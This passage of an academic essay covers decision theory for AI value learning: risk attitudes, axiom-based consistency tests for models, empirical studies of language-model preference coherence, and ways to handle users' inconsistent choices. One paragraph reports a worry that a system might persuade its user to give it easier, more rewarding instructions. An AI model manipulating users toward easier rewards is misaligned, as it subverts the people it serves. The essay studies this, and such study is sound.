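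Buchak's theory makes this division less clear. If caution is a reasonable way to pursue one's ends, even a client who cares only about money has reason to object to the bet, because her adviser got lucky with a strategy she had good reason to reject.

The best argument for a tool is that cautious people can do badly by their own standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues reproduce a broker's illustration of what $10,000 would have become between 1970 and 2014:

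| Portfolio | Final value | Maximum loss |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | $389,519 | 14.0% |
| Moderate | $676,126 | 32.3% |
| Aggressive | $892,028 | 44.4% |

A client may want to avoid losses in any one year and also to be sure of a comfortable retirement. Her adviser can't simply defer to her caution, because which portfolio is cautious depends on which goal she has in mind.

A proxy also has to measure its user's attitude to risk, which is hard. Clatterbuck and colleagues find that choices between hypothetical lotteries are a poor guide, because the results change with the stakes, the probabilities and the method of asking. Asking people how willing they were to take risks in general worked better in a survey of about 22,000 Germans. Their answers were fairly reliable and helped predict behaviour in experiments with real money, but they are too coarse for a learner to work out whether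 someone would take a sure $58 over an even chance of $100 or $36.

Clatterbuck and colleagues conclude that a learner should not assume that any existing theory of risk is true of its users. Some of their evidence against expected utility theory is weaker than they suggest, because refusing a favourable bet for money is often compatible with the theory. They have stronger support for their claim that the same person seems to follow different theories in different situations.

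They also recommend limits on deference. A self-driving car shouldn't copy a driver who likes to go 30 miles per hour over the speed limit. This kind of limit on deference protects other people, so it applies whether or not the driver's preferences are consistent.

A developer whose system acts for many people faces another problem, which Thoma has raised in separate work on artificial agents. Suppose 10,000 users would each take the sure $58 over the gamble. If the system respects that preference, together they receive $580,000. If it gambles for each of them independently, the total will almost certainly be between $670,000 and $690,000, so the developer can regard the gambles as nearly riskless.

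About half the users, however, would get only $36, and the high total wouldn't help them. If the developer could pool the winnings, everyone would receive about $68 and would be glad that the system had gambled. Without pooling, the developer is arguing for imposing a risk on each user to raise a total that none of them receives.

### The system's own choices

Whether an AI system's own choices satisfy the axioms is a separate question, because a consistent system can serve an inconsistent person. Suppose a system assigns a utility of 1 to doing what its user would choose and 0 to doing anything else. It will take the $58 for her, which maximises its expected utility.

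In *Revealed Rationality*, the economist Andrews (2026) proposes using axioms to test and train AI models. He starts from theorems like von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which show that choices satisfy certain conditions if and only if some objective can explain them. A developer can invent choice problems, give them to a model and calculate how far its answers depart from those conditions, without anyone having to decide which answers are correct. The developer can report the result as a score or use it as a penalty in training.

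For example, suppose a model has $10 to spend on fruit:

| Prices | What it buys | Cost of the other basket |
|---|---|---|
| Apples $1, bananas $2 | 2 apples, 4 bananas | $8 |
| Apples $2, bananas $1 | 4 apples, 2 bananas | $8 |

Each time, the model could have bought the other basket and had $2 left for more fruit. Its first purchase suggests that it prefers the basket with more bananas, and its second suggests the opposite. No utility function that increases with the amount of fruit can explain both. The conflict disappears if we count a basket as rejected only when it cost less than 80% of what the model spent, so the penalty is 1 − 0.8 = 0.2.

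Andrews describes a similar penalty for probabilities. If a model assigns rain a 60% chance and no rain a 50% chance, someone who bets against both is certain to win 5 cents for every dollar staked. A third penalty covers investments with uncertain returns. It is zero exactly when the model's choices are consistent with some set of beliefs and a utility function in which each extra dollar adds no more utility than the one before.

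Andrews stresses that a model could pass every consistency test and still have terrible goals. The choice of axioms also matters, because subjective expected utility, the version of the theory for cases where the probabilities aren't given, rules out a preference for known risks over unknown ones. That preference might be sensible for an AI system, and Andrews notes that researchers have developed tests for weaker theories that allow it.

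Andrews also suggests giving the model a fixed role, such as weather forecaster, and testing for consistency within that role. But if the model's role is to answer as a particular user, penalizing inconsistency would train it to describe her as more consistent than she is.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to limit how far consistency extends for safety reasons. A system that compares rewards across contexts has an incentive to move into the more rewarding ones, perhaps by persuading its user to give it easier instructions. They propose systems that have complete preferences within each context but none between contexts. This is compatible with Andrews's tests, as long as developers don't also penalise the gaps between roles.

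### How consistent language models are

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models to choose between two outcomes at a time from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes produced cyclic preferences. Larger models also came closer to valuing lotteries by their expected utility. Yet GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, which illustrates Andrews's point that coherence is not enough.

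In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) tested such preferences with 100 "ladders" of seven statements. Each statement on a ladder improves on the one below it in a single respect. If a model prefers one outcome to another, it should also prefer an improved version of the first outcome to the second. Ajayi and colleagues compared every statement with 30 others and checked whether a model chose it at least as often as the statement below it.

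Across 16 model configurations, this held at every step of the ladder in only 59.5% of cases on average, ranging from 10.1% for a model without the usual later training to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning. When the models compared two statements from the same ladder directly, they picked the better one about 97% of the time. The main test is strict because each comparison used 20 answers, and a single changed answer can make a ladder fail. Reasoning raised the results of the three GPT-5.4 models by 17 to 33 percentage points but lowered another model's.

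Averaging can make models look more consistent than they are. Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, asked five models which of two moral wrongs was worse. The model's answers leaned towards a single ranking in 36 of 60 sets of questions, but only 8 sets had answers that favoured that ranking with at least 90% probability on every pair. Reversing the order of the two wrongs changed the ranking, or the pattern of violations, in 26 of 30 cases.

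When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers, four of the five models seemed to have a clear moral ranking. For at least three of these four, that ranking matched none of the rankings from the separate sets. Mazeika and colleagues also averaged over the order of the options, so averaging may account for some of the consistency they found.

Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, tested von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms and found fewer violations when models reasoned before answering. But in the tests of continuity and independence, they told the models to maximise money. Those results show how well a model can pursue an assigned goal, and are weak evidence about whether its own preferences satisfy independence. Reasoning models also tended to maximise expected money without being told to. A model that does this might well gamble on behalf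 of someone who would rather have the $58.

These models are all older than the best ones now available, which may be more consistent. But correcting an answer that depends only on which option came first is easy to justify in any model, because neither the user nor the developer has a reason to want the order to matter.

### Random errors

Designers have at least four ways to handle a user's violation. They can enforce the usual axioms, fit a model with weaker axioms, ask the user to resolve the conflict, or keep several interpretations open. The best choice depends on the kind of violation.

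Suppose someone has a consistent ranking of three options but answers one comparison in ten wrongly at random. If a learner asks her about each pair once, her answers will form a cycle about 9% of the time. With ten options there are 120 sets of three, so about eleven would appear cyclical even though her preferences contain no cycles.

Enforcing transitivity works well here because it recovers her actual ranking. The learner could also ask about each pair three times and go with the majority, which would reduce the false cycles to less than 3%. This takes some of her time, and she may repeat her earlier answers from memory. Asking her to reconcile every apparent cycle would waste far more of her time. Keeping several interpretations open does little harm if the learner soon gathers more answers, but it delays the learner's advice until then.

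A model with weaker axioms handles random errors worst of the four, because it can fit an error as if it were a real preference. Tung and colleagues found that it can also learn more slowly.

A value learner can't identify every mistake by checking whether a choice is repeated. Someone may give in to temptation every time she passes the doughnut shop. A stable pattern is evidence against random error, but it doesn't prove that the person endorses the pattern.

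### Stable caution

The woman who prefers $58 would give the same answer if the learner asked her again, so a learner that enforces independence and gambles for her overrides her preference. A designer who agrees with Savage may think this serves her better, but that is a substantive judgement about risk, and the designer should not describe it as removing noise.

A learner that fitted Buchak's rule would get the woman her $58, but it would need more data, and the risk function it found might not apply at other stakes. It would also preserve her caution even if the caution came from a misunderstanding.

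Asking could reveal such a misunderstanding. The learner might tell her that the gamble pays $10 more on average and ask whether she expects to face many similar choices. If she understands this and still wants the $58, the learner seems to have no right to refuse, since the risk is hers alone. But the way the learner asks can influence her choice. In the Osnabrück experiment, Savage's argument and Allais's argument each changed many people's choices. The learner should therefore present both arguments or neither, because presenting only one would partly create the preference it reports.

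The learner could also remain uncertain about why she is cautious. Under the previous section's three explanations of her choices, the gamble is worth $52, $64 or $68 to her. Under all three, the gamble is better than a sure $50 and worse than a sure $70. The learner can act alone in those cases and consult her when the sure amount is between $52 and $68. It will be slow to act if many decisions fall in that range.

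It might seem better to avoid the delay by averaging over the explanations. If the learner considers them equally likely, the gamble is worth about $61.33 on average, so it should gamble. But this average treats uncertainty about her values in the way that expected utility theory treats any other uncertainty. If the learner applies her own risk function to the three figures instead, the gamble is worth

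52 + (2/3)² × (64 − 52) + (1/3)² × (68 − 64) ≈ $57.78,

so it should take the $58. A learner that averages has therefore not stayed neutral about independence.

### Cycles with a reason behind them

Maurice's cycle is also stable, and he can explain each preference in it. A learner that enforces transitivity has to reverse one of these preferences without knowing which one he would give up.

A model that allows cycles can record all three preferences, but it still has to do something when he wants to book. If it offers him two holidays at a time and lets him compare the winner with the third, the order of its questions determines where he goes:

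| First choice | He picks | Then he compares it with | He ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | Home | Mountaineering | Mountaineering |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome | Home | Home |
| Mountaineering or home | Mountaineering | Rome | Rome |

Preserving a violation can give a system as much influence over someone as correcting it does. The learner would have decided Maurice's holiday even though he would make every choice himself.

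The learner does better to ask for his reasons. If he says that staying at home is cowardly only when he has turned down the mountains, a fuller description of the outcomes can remove the cycle. The learner has then corrected its own description of his preferences, not the preferences themselves.

If he still holds all three preferences after the learner has described the holidays as he sees them, any booking will go against one of those preferences. The learner should show him the conflict and let him choose among all three holidays at once. This takes some effort, and he may resent doing work he wanted the system to do for him. If the learner can't reach him before the offer closes, it can book something refundable to keep the different interpretations open for a while, provided he is willing to pay extra.
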